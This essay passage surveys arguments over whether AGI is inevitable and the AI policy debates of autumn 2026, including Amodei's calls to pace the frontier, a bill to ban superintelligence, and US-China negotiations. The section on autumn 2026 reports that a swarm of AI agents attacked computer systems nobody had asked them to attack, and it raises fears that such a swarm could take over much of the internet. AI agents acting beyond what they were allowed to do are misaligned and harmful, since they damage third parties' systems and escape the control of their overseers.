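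The inventor Ray Kurzweil believes that each technology improves rapidly and then levels off, but a new one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the merger of human and machine intelligence our "destiny". Fisher and Severini trace such ideas to the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal mining. Adams predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

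*On Inevitability* objects that one could extend the same trends toward several incompatible futures. Faster computers might lead to independent superintelligence, for instance, or to people uploading their own minds. We can't tell from Kurzweil's trend which of these to expect.

Some of the disagreement has become more technical since Fisher and Severini published their study in January 2025. For example, METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is a measurement, and it should matter to people whatever they believe about Henry Adams. But benchmarks can't predict whether governments will enforce a treaty, so people still have to rely largely on their reading of history to judge whether AGI is unavoidable.

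They also warn that believing in transformative AGI creates pressure to get it first. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge included competition in his 1993 prediction of superintelligent machines, arguing that the rewards were so large that people would do anything to build them. In the two-country game, someone who believes Vinge sets q to 1.

Some critics think the people who spread this belief do so for money. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that talk of AI's inevitability serves the companies and investors who profit from it. The essay by Barnett and colleagues fits that description well. They conclude that full automation is inevitable and good, then invite software engineers to apply for jobs at their company.

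A financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Bell and Gray did file on the same day, regardless of who cites the fact. Commercial interest also doesn't always lead people to the same conclusion. Luke Drago co-founded another AI company, yet he rejects determinism. In *Technocalvinism*, he argues that people can at least influence which technologies arrive first, for example by developing tools that help workers sooner than agents that replace them. Barnett and colleagues could accept this much, since they allow that people can delay a technology, and they give no date by which full automation must arrive.

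### The politics of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), the head of the leading AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast Anthropic and its rivals should move. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

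He proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This is a sensible first move in a coordination game, because outside evaluators make it easier for rivals to believe that a company is being careful.

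In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first reason bears on whether AGI is unavoidable, since the other two are reasons for choosing to build it. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that safe AI was impossible.

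Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favorably to the September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous and that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but he doesn't trust the companies to regulate themselves. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that kept each company in its current position would suit it well.

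On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter plan. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. An AGI that only matched human ability might escape the permanent ban, but it would still need the department's approval before deployment.

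Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their support matters to the argument about competition because companies need skilled people to build AGI, and these two were asking the government to stop their own employers' work.

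Cappelletti gives the bill little chance in a Republican-majority Congress and notes that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. If the bill fails, lawmakers will have declined to stop AGI, which is different from being unable to stop it.

The US government did take some smaller steps. During a state visit in September, it agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and according to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence recommended measures similar to his evaluators. The hotline lets the two governments tell each other about dangerous failures without limiting what either country builds. Those reports could help them reach the shared view of the danger that an agreement would require.

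Agreeing on terms would be difficult. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual agreement. The threat might make China more willing to negotiate, but a country that expects to stay behind has a strong reason to cheat. A lasting agreement would probably have to offer China a share of AI's benefits and a way to check that American companies had slowed down too.
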